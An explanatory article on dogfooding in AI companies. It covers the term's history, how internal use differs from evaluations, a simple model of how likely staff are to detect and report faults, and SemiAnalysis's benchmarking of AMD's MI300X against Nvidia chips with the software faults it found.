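# Dogfooding in AI: how makers of chips and models use their own systems, and what that use tests

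## What dogfooding is, and what an AI company can test on itself

Dogfooding is a software industry term for a company using its own product for real work, partly to find faults and usually before customers get it. For example, a team may write an operating system on computers that run the previous day's version of it, or a security firm may install a new release on its own laptops before shipping it.

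Companies that make AI chips or models can also use their own products. A chip maker can train models on its own chips, and a model developer can have its staff write code with a model that nobody outside the company has seen. Do these companies do this, and what do they learn from it that they don't already learn from their tests?

### Where the word comes from

The name comes from pet food, though accounts differ on how. *Eating Your Own Dog Food* (Harrison, 2006), an editorial in the magazine *IEEE Software*, gives two stories. In one, television commercials for Alpo dog food emphasized that the actor Lorne Greene fed Alpo to his own dogs. In the other, the president of Kal Kan Pet Food ate a can of the company's product every year at the shareholders' meeting.

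The Microsoft part of the history is firmer because Paul Maritz, the man responsible, tells it himself in GeekWire's *Eat your own dog food*. He traced the phrase to Jim Harris, a Microsoft sales chief who liked to end presentations by asking whether the dogs would eat the dog food, meaning whether customers would want the product. Maritz applied the phrase to his own team. In 1988 he was running LAN Manager, a networking product with no customers and a strong rival in Novell, and he emailed his team that if they had no users, they would have to become the users. Brian Valentine, an engineering leader, then set up an internal server named "dogfood", and the word spread through the company.

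Microsoft took dogfooding furthest with Windows NT, an operating system of 4.3 million lines of code. According to *Programming Windows*, a history of the system, the lab that assembled NT was running on it by March 1991, more than two years before Microsoft put it on sale. *Climbing the Peak*, Zachary's (1993) report for the Wall Street Journal, says that most projects of the time combined their parts only occasionally, but David Cutler, who led the NT team, demanded a complete new version, or build, nearly every morning so that his programmers could work on it. The version that staff run is the internal build, and the version that customers receive is the public build.

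### How it differs from tests, betas and attacks

Zachary's report describes several ways the NT team tested its system, of which only the first was dogfooding. By day, the programmers used the new build for their own work. By night, testers ran it on 200 computers under strains that real users would rarely cause, such as reading and writing files without pause until morning, and counted the machines that failed. On a great night, only 2% did. In October 1992, Microsoft also released a test version to customers.

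The night runs were evaluation, meaning a prepared test with a scoring rule. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines evaluation of AI systems in much the same way, as giving the system an input and then applying grading logic to its output. Someone picks the task and decides beforehand what counts as success. In dogfooding, the task comes from a person's job, and a fault comes to light only if that person notices and reports it.

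Evaluations are therefore far easier to repeat than dogfooding. A team can run the same tests on every change and see whether something that used to work has got worse, which engineers call a regression. Staff can usually say only that the product feels off. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, observes that teams can make a lot of progress with manual testing, dogfooding and intuition, but can no longer tell real regressions from noise once the product is in wide use. Anthropic first developed its coding tool, Claude Code, using feedback from employees and outside users. It added evaluations later, first for narrow matters such as concision and then for harder ones such as over-engineering.

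A scoring rule can also be wrong. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher found that some tasks were ambiguous and that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With those faults fixed and a less restrictive setup around it, the model scored 95%.

Google's *Larger Testing*, a chapter on how the company tests big systems, classifies dogfooding as "user evaluation", along with experiments on unwitting users and comparisons by human raters. It lists functional tests and load tests separately. The grouping makes sense because staff contribute their reactions to a feature in the real deployment environment.

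In beta testing, a company gives an unfinished product to outsiders, who use it on their own machines and in their own ways. Google has also used a Trusted Tester program for friends and family of its employees, which falls between dogfooding and beta testing.

In red-teaming, a company asks people to attack the product, for example by trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model. Employees using the product for their ordinary work won't try that, so it can serve them well for months and still have a flaw that an attacker would find in an afternoon.

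A rule against using rivals' products is a purchasing policy, and it can work against the purpose of dogfooding. Harrison argued that engineers who use only their own company's tools keep reproducing the tools' bad features, since they may not know that an alternative exists. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web publishing system Drupal, quoted the passage with approval and added in *Excessive dogfooding and zealotism* that Drupal developers should sometimes build with something else. Letting staff stop using the company's tools is also useful, because when an engineer quietly goes back to a competitor's tool, the company learns something that a ban would have hidden.

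### The layers of an AI product

What an AI company can test on itself depends on which layers of an AI product it makes, and few companies make them all. These layers involve two kinds of computation, training and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its output on many examples is good enough. Inference runs the trained model, for instance to answer a user's question.

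The lowest layer is the chip, which does the arithmetic. A workload is the actual task that someone gives a system, such as a training run or a code change. A chip maker's ordinary office workloads, such as email and payroll, don't need an AI chip. To put its chips to real use, the company has to train or run its own models, and on a great many chips at once, because some faults appear only at that scale.

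A company can also dogfood its low-level software, which includes the drivers, compilers and small routines that turn a model's operations into instructions for the chip. This should mean running real jobs on the version that customers can download. Engineers who work near the software's developers tend to run a private copy with last week's patches, so they test something no customer has. Similarly, Microsoft's chief information officer admitted in 2008 that the company had always upgraded its own machines from a beta version, while customers moved from one finished release to the next.

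A training framework, such as PyTorch or JAX, is the library researchers use to write a model and spread its training over many machines. Its maker dogfoods it by training serious models with it. The models need to be serious because subtle errors are a bigger worry than crashes. A subtle error may leave a model only slightly worse than it should have been, and a team will catch that only if it cares how the model turns out.

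An AI company can also test the model itself by using it on the company's own code, documents and questions. Model developers have an advantage here because their staff write software all day, as do many of their customers.

A model usually runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) is evaluating the model and the harness together. Everyday use also tests the two together, so staff who run a new model in an experimental harness have not yet tried what customers will get.

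The application is what a person opens, such as a chat window or a coding tool. Dogfooding it properly requires an ordinary account with the usual limits on usage, which the company's employees may well not have.

A fault in one layer can also show up in another. A compiler error that makes the arithmetic slightly wrong may appear as an odd word in an answer, and the employee who sees it will probably blame the model.

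### Reasons for and against

The simplest reason to dogfood is that it finds faults early, often ones the developer would never have looked for. In Joel on Software's *What is the Work of Dogs in this Country?* (2001), the author had written a feature for importing web pages and thought it worked. A colleague then began importing other sites and found about ten bugs. Some sites, for example, had pictures with question marks in their names, which are legal on the web but not in file names.

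Internal use can also produce realistic load, though employees sometimes need encouragement to take part. Raymond Chen, a developer on Windows 95, wanted colleagues to try a new network protocol. In *Force-feeding the dogfood* (2005), he recalls putting useful debugging documents on his own machine and making the protocol the only way to reach them. People installed it to get the documents. This tested both the software on their machines and the server side, which had to handle many connections at once. Chen remembered finding a variety of interesting bugs.

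Dogfooding gives quick feedback, because the person who finds a fault may work a few doors from the person who can fix it. Buyers also notice whether a company uses its own products. In February 1980, Apple's president ordered the company to stop buying typewriters, because he thought it should prove the typewriter obsolete internally before trying to convince customers.

But people who depend on unfinished software lose time whenever it breaks. When the NT build was late on a Monday morning in May 1993, Cutler stormed into the lab complaining that the whole morning was going to waste. Dogfooding also makes leaks more likely, because more employees have access to the unreleased product. If the product is a powerful AI model, using it internally can itself be dangerous.

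The objection most relevant to testing is that staff are unrepresentative users. Coding Horror's *The Difficulty of Dogfooding* argues from a programmer's experience that developers are good testers of tools for developers but usually the wrong audience for anything else. Staff also tend to do the same things in the same way. Chen never installed Windows 95 the same way twice, and in *Sampling every flavor of dogfood in the store* (2005) he recalled that early in the project nearly every attempt ran into some strange problem. His colleagues were all running the same builds, but it took his deliberately unusual installations to find those faults.

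An outage in July 2024 showed how valuable dogfooding can be. The American security company CrowdStrike, whose Falcon software watches customers' computers for attacks, had left the practice out of one part of its work. On July 19, a faulty Falcon update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and emergency call centers.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company released updates. New versions of the program went through automated tests and then a staged rollout, which started with dogfooding on CrowdStrike's own machines before moving to early adopters and finally everyone else. New detection settings, which told the program what to look for, went out after only an automated check. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, explained the difference to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives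 in September 2024 by saying that the settings "are not code" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). CrowdStrike sent out ten to twelve settings updates a day, each to all customers at once.

The July update contained an input for which the program had no matching rule. A bug in the checker let it through, the program tried to read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the feature in March and had since sent out four updates of the same type without trouble. Meyers (2024) conceded in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* that the tests had not included this case. This was a gap in evaluation coverage, which is the share of real conditions of use, weighted by how often they occur, in which a company's tests would reveal a fault.

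Dogfooding would almost certainly have closed the gap. The update could crash any Windows machine that had a recent version of the program and was online to receive it, so a handful of staff laptops would have been enough. Meyers told the subcommittee that CrowdStrike now treats settings as code and runs them internally first, and that it would catch a repeat before customers saw it. The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) pointed out that nobody asked him why the company hadn't done so before. The question would have been fair, since Google's testing chapter had already warned that defects often come from configuration rather than code.

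The CrowdStrike fault was easy to catch through internal use because it appeared immediately, whoever was using the computer. The privacy problem with Google Buzz, a social network that Google added to Gmail in 2010, depended on who was using it. Google had tested Buzz on more than 20,000 employees but skipped its Trusted Tester program, according to eWeek's *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated, Google Says*, and there was an outcry over privacy within days of launch. The product manager, Todd Jackson, conceded that feedback from 20,000 Googlers "isn't quite the same" as releasing Buzz to Gmail users, according to Gizmodo's *Google Admits Buzz Testing Sucked*. Buzz made a list of contacts from the people a user emailed most, and could show that list to the public. Those people are mostly colleagues on a work account but may include a doctor or a former husband on a private one, so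 testing with another 20,000 employees would probably not have revealed the problem.

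## How internal use finds faults, and how to estimate what it misses

A company can roughly estimate the size of a gap like the one in Google's testing of Buzz if it knows how its staff and its customers each use the product.

### From a fault to a fix

Suppose a chatbot sometimes drops the last rows of a long table that a user pastes in. For internal use to reveal this, an employee has to paste in a long table, the chatbot has to drop some rows, and the answer has to be visibly wrong. The employee then has to notice the error and report it, and an engineer has to trace it to its cause.

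Often, staff never create the conditions in which a fault appears. Engineers who need a total may query a database instead of pasting in a table. *Dogfooding Is Not an Eval Strategy*, a tianpan.co commentary for people who build AI products, gives the example of the empty prompt box that a new user sees. Most employees last saw it as newcomers months ago.

If the chatbot does drop some rows, the user may not notice. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed computers, which nobody could overlook, but a chatbot that has lost 12 rows out of 400 still gives a total, worded as confidently as usual. An agent may also make its mistake several steps before it produces anything that a person reads.

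Whether the employee notices an error depends on what they already know. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which people overlooked some of the models' errors, particularly on difficult questions. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to give Claude tasks that were low-stakes or whose results they could easily check. This helps them notice errors, but it also keeps them away from tasks where errors are hard to see. One security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that it took experience to recognize the problem.

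An employee who notices an error may correct it without reporting it. In tianpan.co's *Dogfooding Your Agent Is Not QA* (2026), a support manager finds a wrong refund amount in a drafted reply. Fixing the number takes eight seconds and filing a bug takes eight minutes, so the manager only fixes the number, and the company's records show a completed task.

That story is only an illustration, but data from Google suggest that reports are rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used Cider Chat, an assistant built into the company's internal programming tool, over nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on only about 200 of 36,000 turns. An automated reading of their messages found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns, or roughly 2,500. Even if every click had been a thumbs down on an answer that displeased them,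 they would have rated only about 8% of those answers. This is only a rough estimate of how often developers report faults, since a correct answer can annoy a developer, and a developer who never clicks may still complain to a colleague.

Finally, an engineer has to find the cause, but a fault in a language model may not recur on demand because models choose their words partly at random. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that many requests had a small chance, often below 1%, of producing the unwanted output they were looking for. An engineer who repeats a request with a 1% failure rate ten times will see nothing wrong about 90% of the time, and may well close the report.

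### The chance that anyone reports it

To estimate how likely a report is, divide the use of a product into categories, such as questions about pasted tables and requests to fix code. Let qᵢ be the share of staff sessions that fall in category i, and dᵢ the probability that the fault appears in a session of that kind. Multiplying the two and adding up over all categories gives Σ qᵢdᵢ, the probability that the fault appears in a staff session picked at random. If this probability is small and the sessions are independent of one another, then over N sessions:

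chance of at least one occurrence ≈ 1 − exp(−N Σ qᵢdᵢ)

If r is the probability that an employee notices and reports an occurrence, then:

chance of at least one report ≈ 1 − exp(−r N Σ qᵢdᵢ)

Suppose a chatbot drops rows in one in five sessions that involve a long table. Customers paste in long tables in 10% of their sessions, so they encounter the fault in 2% of sessions. Staff do so in only 0.05% of theirs, so they encounter it in 0.01%. In 5,000 staff sessions, the expected number of occurrences is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39%. If staff report one occurrence in ten, the chance of a report is about 5%. After release, customers encounter the fault 20,000 times in a million sessions. Even if they reported only one occurrence in a thousand, the company would receive about 20 complaints.

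If staff reported every occurrence, the chance of a report would rise to only 39%. With r = 0.1 and the same kind of use, the company would need about 300,000 staff sessions for a 95% chance of a report. Changing the mix of use is far more effective. If staff pasted in long tables as often as customers do, the original 5,000 sessions would produce about 100 occurrences and ten reports. If someone already suspected a problem with tables, 15 sessions spent only on them would give a 96% chance of seeing it. This is why Raymond Chen's deliberately odd installations of Windows 95 turned up so many problems.

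A company can't know dᵢ for a fault it hasn't found, but it can use the formula to calculate how common a fault must be for internal use to catch it. With 5,000 sessions and r = 0.1, a fault must appear in at least 0.6% of staff sessions to have a 95% chance of being reported. This estimate is optimistic because it treats sessions as independent, and they aren't. Fifty engineers who share documents and habits learn less from 5,000 sessions than 5,000 strangers would from one session each.

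A company can also raise r without asking anyone to write more reports. tianpan.co suggests comparing an agent's draft with what the employee actually sent, looking for people who rephrase a question immediately after getting an answer, and searching the company's chat channels for phrases such as "you have to". Nam and colleagues used the tone of developers' messages to pick out 13 times as many turns as the thumbs buttons did. They agreed with the label on 85% of the messages they checked from those marked as negative.

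Internal use can miss rare faults even if staff use the product exactly as customers do. Jones and colleagues point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day. A fault that appears once in a million sessions has a 0.5% chance of appearing in 5,000 staff sessions, but will appear about 1,000 times in a billion. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce the bad output, even if it hasn't yet done so, and extrapolate from the requests most likely to produce it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual result. The method assumes that test requests resemble real ones, so it can't correct for differences between how staff and customers use the product.

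### Operational profiles and the usability curve

Software engineers call the shares qᵢ for all of a system's operations its operational profile. John Musa, who had managed software projects at Bell Labs, set out the idea in 1993. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, he explained it using Fone Follower, a disguised version of a real AT&T product that forwarded calls and faxes. Musa listed the system's operations and the probability of each, then divided the tests in proportion. Processing a fax made up 17% of use, so it received 85 of the 500 test cases. Operations whose failure would be especially serious could get extra weight.

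Evaluation coverage depends on the customers' operational profile, which is how often they use the system for each kind of task. A company that weights its tests by what its own staff do will measure coverage for its staff instead of its customers.

Musa also distinguished a fault, which is a defect in the software, from a failure, which is what the user experiences when a fault takes effect. Engineers can remove many faults and barely reduce failures. Zhao illustrates this with Adams's study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each took effect only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that takes effect every five years would prevent ten. But if 5,000 customers ran the product at once, the maker could expect each of the rare faults to cause about one failure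 a year, even though each is negligible for a single office.

The method assumes a company can estimate what its customers do. Musa thought this was usually easy, because the business side of a company tends to have figures from an earlier release or from the plan that justified the product. It is harder for a chatbot, whose users can ask for anything in any words. Musa's testers chose between variants of an operation with equal probability, which is reasonable for fax numbers. With language models, the wording can determine whether a request succeeds. Sclar and colleagues, whom Zhao cites, changed the format of prompts without changing their meaning, and the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, an older open model, varied by up to 76 percentage points. A company would need to know how often its customers use each wording, as well as what they ask about.

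How often a model succeeds depends on the mix of tasks it is given. In Zhao's example, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Someone whose questions were nine-tenths of the first kind would see it succeed 87% of the time, while someone with the opposite mix would see it succeed 59% of the time.

Published data on customers help only partly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) regularly updates figures on what people use ChatGPT for, but covers only accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical uses because they exclude enterprise accounts and Codex, its coding agent. A company with several kinds of customer needs a profile for each.

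Research on usability produced a similar formula. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, reanalyzed 11 studies. In five of these, researchers watched people use a program, and in six, evaluators inspected an interface for problems. If λ is the probability that one person's session reveals the average problem, then k people will reveal this share of all the problems:

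1 − (1 − λ)^k

When λ is small, this is almost the same as 1 − exp(−kλ), which has the form of the detection formula. The average λ was 0.31, so five people would find about 84% of the problems. But λ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 across studies, and at 0.12, five people would find only 47%.

Nielsen and Landauer noted that a problem is found only if a user runs into it and the experimenter recognizes it, so λ already includes something like r. In their user tests, an experimenter watched the user, but in dogfooding the user has to do the experimenter's job too, while trying to get other work done.

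The curve also rests on simplifying assumptions. Nielsen and Landauer assumed that the chance of finding a problem doesn't depend on earlier sessions or on which other problems people find, and that one average λ can represent problems of very different difficulty. They acknowledged that real problems differ and sometimes occur together. The curve still fitted their data well, but extending it to rare problems is riskier. Suppose that half of the problems have a λ of 0.6 and the other half 0.02, which still averages 0.31. Five people would then reveal 54% of the problems instead of 84%, and 15 people would reveal 63% instead of nearly all. There is a hint of this in one of the studies, where 15 people testing a set of office programs ran into 145 problems, but 76 of the problems came up for just one person each. If a company's staff stop reporting new problems, they may have found only the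 ones that are easy to find.

### Expert users and features that staff don't need

Nielsen and Landauer noted that λ could depend on whether the test users represent the real ones. Employees may start out unrepresentative and become more so as they learn to phrase requests in ways they know will work, which is called expert-user bias. tianpan.co describes colleagues telling each other to add "as of today" to a request, since the agent otherwise uses old data. New employees pick up the phrase without ever seeing the failure behind it. People also stop asking for things that have gone wrong a few times, so the failure rate for those requests drops to zero. In the formula, avoiding a kind of request lowers qᵢ, and phrasing it to avoid the failure lowers dᵢ.

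Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, provide a rough measure of how much an expert's help can matter. They gave the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Terra 40 tasks in which it had to prove a claim to a checking program by following a set protocol. It passed 9 with the standard prompt, 9 with a prompt like a student's, 14 with one like an engineer's and 22 with one like an expert's. An expert would therefore have seen 18 failures where a student saw 31. The users were simulated, and the expert's prompt supplied knowledge about the problem as well as good phrasing, but employees also supply such knowledge when they ask a model about code they wrote.

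Staff also concentrate on certain kinds of work. In Anthropic's survey, 55% of respondents used Claude every day for debugging and 42% for understanding code. The mix can change quickly. Planning and design rose from 1% to 10% of internal Claude Code use in six months, so a company's profile of staff use may be out of date within half a year.

A company can limit expert-user bias by continually bringing in people who haven't learned the tricks for using the system, such as contractors or employees in their first week, and recording their success rate separately. If they do much worse than experienced staff on similar tasks, customers probably will too.

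Some features have no suitable tester among employees. GitLab sells a platform for planning, writing and releasing software, and its own staff use it for their work. Its *Dogfooding for R&D* ties internal use to a feature's maturity. Staff don't have to use a feature while it is still in planning or moving toward its "minimal" stage, though its product manager should already have asked colleagues about the need for it. As it moves from minimal to "viable", designated employees should use it extensively, and it can't count as viable without internal use. After that, they should use only that feature for the job and tell the product manager when they can't.

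The policy also explicitly exempts from dogfooding any feature that research shows GitLab's users want but that doesn't fit how GitLab itself works. For such a feature, qᵢ is close to zero whatever the policy requires, and GitLab would learn little by making employees invent a use for it, so it has to learn about the feature from customers. Even for features its staff do use, product managers should, under the policy, weigh internal feedback heavily, then compare it with what they know about large and small customers, and ask customers if they are unsure.

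GitLab reports that features its staff have dogfooded are more successful than others. This may be partly because dogfooding improves them, but features that suit a software company's own staff are also likely to suit its customers.

### Small declines in quality

An employee can notice a missing row much more easily than a slight overall decline in a model. Suppose an update lowers a model's success rate from 70% to 67%. Someone who gives each version 100 tasks should expect three fewer successes from the updated one, but chance alone typically moves either count by four or five.

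To find out whether the fall is real, a company has to decide how much error it will accept. A common choice is a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it happened. The number of tasks needed for each version is then:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,750

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates, the middle part measures how much results vary by chance, and 0.03 is the size of the fall. Detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many tasks. An employee who gave the model 20 tasks a day would need about nine months with each version, so one person's impression can't establish whether there was a fall.

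A large company's staff may give a model 3,750 tasks in a morning, but they don't score the results, and they may give the new version harder work than the old one. A prepared test avoids both problems. It can also use fewer tasks if both versions attempt the same ones, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out.

Staff impressions are more useful when a new model gets worse mainly at one kind of work. A three-point fall in the average success rate could come from a 30-point fall, from 70% to 40%, in one-tenth of tasks. Someone who did only those tasks would need about 40 scored tasks with each version to detect the change, and might well notice it within a week. If one team insists that a new model is worse while everyone else is happy with it, the company should test that team's kind of work before relying on the average.

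### Faults nobody thought to test for

Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures so that engineers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a product will fail in its intended use. Debug testing favors hard or suspicious cases, while acceptance testing needs cases that represent the intended use. Dogfooding isn't especially good at either, since employees neither try to break the product nor use it as customers do.

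Dogfooding can find faults that nobody thought to test for. If a test set contains no long tables, it can't reveal the dropped rows, however many times the company runs it. The 5,000 staff sessions had a 5% chance of producing a report. A test that does include long tables may still miss the fault if its scoring rule checks only that the chatbot answered with a number. An employee can object without a rule written in advance, for example because an answer is too slow, condescending or addressed to a colleague who left last year.

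Employees' expertise makes them poor stand-ins for customers, but it also helps them notice wrong answers. An accountant at the company who pastes last month's expenses into the chatbot already knows roughly what the total should be, and may be the first person to see that the chatbot got it wrong. Engineers can then add long tables like this one to the test set, so the next version will be tested on them even if the accountant doesn't use it.

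## Companies that sell AI chips: AMD and Nvidia

A company that sells AI chips can dogfood them only by training or running large models itself, with the same software its customers use. In 2024, AMD, which competes with Nvidia, did too little of this. Outsiders who tried to train models on AMD's chips ran into faults that AMD either hadn't noticed or had fixed only in its internal software.

### How SemiAnalysis tested the chips

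*MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) describes a five-month comparison of AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100 and H200. All three are GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. SemiAnalysis, an outside firm that sells research on the chip industry to investors and others, ran the comparison.

SemiAnalysis wanted to know what an ordinary customer would experience, so it tested Nvidia's chips with public, stable software. It tested AMD's MI300X with the public stable release, a public nightly build, and two versions that few customers would use. AMD's engineers made one of those two specially for SemiAnalysis in November. It took about 60 commands and five hours to assemble, while Nvidia's ready-made package needed one line of code. The other was an experimental build from December 21 that AMD hadn't yet merged into its main code.

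The simplest test measured how fast each chip multiplied matrices (tables of numbers), which is most of the arithmetic in training a language model. Speed depends on the dimensions of the matrices, so SemiAnalysis used four sizes from Meta's training of its Llama 70B model, plus one standard size. For example, each chip multiplied a 16,384 × 1,280 matrix by a 1,280 × 8,192 one. SemiAnalysis cleared the chip's cache between runs, so that no run reused data from the previous one, and took the median speed. The MI300X came close to the H100 in a benchmark then circulating online, but the benchmark's makers hadn't cleared the cache properly and had reported only the fastest run.

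AMD advertised 1,307 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) for the MI300X in 16-bit arithmetic, but SemiAnalysis measured about 620, or 47%. Nvidia advertised 989 for the H100 and H200, and SemiAnalysis measured about 720, or 73%. The MI300X was therefore 14% slower than the Nvidia chips when tested, although its advertised speed was 32% higher. At 73% of its advertised speed, it would have reached about 950. The hardware may account for some of the shortfall, since no chip sustains its advertised peak. Software clearly mattered too, because the MI300X reached 620 with AMD's custom software build and was slower with the public release.

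SemiAnalysis then timed the training of four models on a single server with eight GPUs. The models were a small GPT-style model, Llama 3 8B, four layers of Llama 3 70B, and Mistral 7B, which looks back over only a limited window of text. When the MI300X ran the public software or the November build, Nvidia's chips beat it on all four. With the December 21 build, the MI300X beat both Nvidia chips on the two Llama tests in 16-bit arithmetic, though it still lost on the small model and narrowly trailed the H100 on Mistral. AMD's engineers had software that made the chip competitive, but SemiAnalysis expected customers to wait another three to six months for it.

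With two nodes, the H100 was 10% to 25% faster. SemiAnalysis also timed 32 GPUs on all-reduce, an operation in which the GPUs add up their results and each receives the total. At the message sizes common in training, the AMD system ran at half the speed of the H100 system. The systems used different kinds of network, so this result reflects the network as well as the chips.

SemiAnalysis makes money from investors' interest in whether AMD can catch up with Nvidia, which is a reason to be wary of its predictions. Its measurements deserve more trust because it published much of its test code, showed both companies its draft results and delayed publication at AMD's request to include the December 21 build. It also found two errors in its own test program and reran everything. If anything, its choice of settings slightly favored AMD.

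### Three faults in AMD's software

The most striking fault was in attention, the step in which a language model calculates which earlier words matter for the current one. AMD's documentation recommended its version of PyTorch's standard attention routine, but for a couple of months in the summer of 2024 that routine ran at less than 20 TFLOP/s, under 2% of the chip's advertised speed.

The slowness was in the backward pass. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model's internal numbers to improve the prediction. The backward pass normally takes about twice as long as the forward pass. A detailed timing record showed it taking far longer, and according to Patel and colleagues, nobody at AMD noticed until the company received a bug report. Training still ran, so only someone who knew how long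 it should take could see the problem.

Another fault appeared when SemiAnalysis used AMD's attention routine with torch.compile, a PyTorch feature that translates a model's code into a faster form. The program stopped with an error because one of the routine's outputs had the wrong number of dimensions. AMD had fixed this in its internal build on May 30, but the fix didn't reach any public build until October, after SemiAnalysis had pointed out the problem.

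The remaining fault concerned two PyTorch commands, torch.matmul and F.linear, which both multiply matrices and should run at the same speed. AMD has two libraries for this: rocBLAS, which is older, and hipBLASLt, which AMD had optimized better for the MI300X. AMD had connected torch.matmul to hipBLASLt but left F.linear on the slower rocBLAS. Most people who build models in PyTorch use F.linear, so they got the slow version, but an engineer who checked the chip's speed with torch.matmul would not have seen the problem.

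### Why AMD missed them

AMD's engineers often worked on custom software images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. An engineer whose image included the May 30 fix could use torch.compile all summer without seeing the error. In the detection formula, dᵢ (the probability that the fault appears in a session) was zero for anyone using such an image, so more internal use of that image would not have revealed the fault.

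The evidence is less direct for the other two faults, since SemiAnalysis doesn't document which software each AMD engineer was running. But custom images could easily have kept engineers from encountering those faults too. The December 21 build, for example, used a separate attention library instead of PyTorch's standard routine, so anyone who worked with that build would have tested code that most customers never ran. AMD's custom setups also required users to change many default settings, and the matrix fault was in a default setting.

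Patel and colleagues recommended that AMD's engineers use the public images and that its executives personally try the products customers get, preferably on a livestream. A livestream would make it hard for an engineer to step in unnoticed with a private patch.

In November 2024, a senior vice president at AMD said that the company ran more than 200,000 automated tests every evening. SemiAnalysis doubted that these properly covered speed or whether models trained correctly. A test that checks only whether two matrices multiply correctly will pass even if the calculation is slow. AMD needed a test with a time limit to catch the slow attention routine, and a test comparing the speeds of two commands that each gave the right answer to catch the matrix fault. A test for the torch.compile error would have passed on the internal build, which no longer had the error.

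The number of tests is therefore a poor measure of evaluation coverage. Even one nightly test that trained a small model using the public release and reported any crash or slowdown would probably have caught the torch.compile error and the slow attention routine.

### Too few chips

Some faults appear only when many GPUs work together, so engineers with few GPUs can't find them. AMD's communications team maintains RCCL, the library that GPUs use to exchange results. In December 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, the team had stable access to fewer than 32 MI300X chips, so it couldn't count on running even SemiAnalysis's 32-GPU test. Nvidia's equivalent team could use a cluster of 11,000 H100s. TensorWave, a cloud company that had bought AMD's chips, was letting AMD's engineers use some of them for free to fix the software.

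AMD's engineers had more GPUs to work with by the following spring. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) report in *AMD 2.0* that AMD claimed to be renting about 8,000 MI300-series GPUs from cloud companies, about 2,000 of them in the largest cluster. They thought only 3,000 to 4,000 were consistently available, because AMD rented many of the GPUs for short bursts of work. The engineers now had enough chips to work on a single server, but not on large clusters.

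Most of AMD's rental contracts lasted less than a year, while Nvidia kept its internal clusters for several years. Nvidia's clusters included Selene, with thousands of A100 chips, two clusters called Eos, with 4,600 and 11,000 H100s, and dozens of smaller ones. At AMD, engineers effectively had to justify each hour of GPU time as an expense. That makes it hard to get approval for a month-long training run meant mainly to see what breaks.

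### What AMD changed

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, contacted SemiAnalysis within hours of its December 2024 article. The next morning, she and her engineers spent about 90 minutes going through the findings. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said Su acknowledged the gaps in AMD's software, according to The Decoder's *AMD's software woes leave Nvidia unchallenged in AI chip market, study finds* (2024).

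AMD also added MI300X machines to PyTorch's continuous integration (CI), the automated tests that run on every proposed change to the code. There had been none before the article, so a developer could break PyTorch on AMD's main AI chip and get no warning. The new machines also ran some speed tests, which could catch a fault like the slow attention routine. By April 2025, AMD's chips were passing 77% of one group of torch.compile tests, compared with over 90% for Nvidia's.

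*Empowering Developers to Build a Robust PyTorch Ecosystem on AMD ROCm™* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is AMD's own account of its PyTorch testing. By October 2025, AMD had extended PyTorch's continuous integration (CI) to several generations of its chips, from the MI200 series to the MI350 series. It had also published a dashboard showing how many PyTorch tests pass, fail or don't run on its chips. Developers had marked 2,137 tests to be skipped or disabled on AMD hardware, and the team had recently turned on 1,823 of them, or 85%. A skipped test can't fail, so a company can have an excellent pass rate while leaving out the tests its chips are most likely to fail.

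AMD's software supports more chips than AMD tests in continuous integration (CI). AMD's *OpenXLA and JAX*, which covers the software behind another training framework, gives three progressively shorter lists of chips: those the compiler supports, those the standard download supports, and those on which CI tests every change. A customer whose chip is only on the longer lists may be the first to try a new version on it.

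### Large training runs

In October 2025, AMD (2025) published a white paper on training a model with two trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. AMD measured the training speed on 768 MI300X chips in a Microsoft Azure cluster and estimated the speed on much larger clusters.

AMD estimated the performance of a 65,536-GPU cluster by running a proportionally smaller workload on 768 GPUs. If each training step processes 128 million tokens (words or pieces of words), each GPU in the larger cluster handles about 1,950. AMD gave its 768 GPUs 1.5 million tokens per step, the same amount per GPU, then adjusted the result for the extra communication in a larger cluster. It estimated that 65,536 GPUs would run at 90% of ideal efficiency.

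This is a reasonable way to estimate speed, but it can't show what would break in a cluster 85 times as large. AMD was measuring performance, not trying to produce a model for people to use. If a rare hardware fault had made the model slightly worse, the speed figures wouldn't have shown it.

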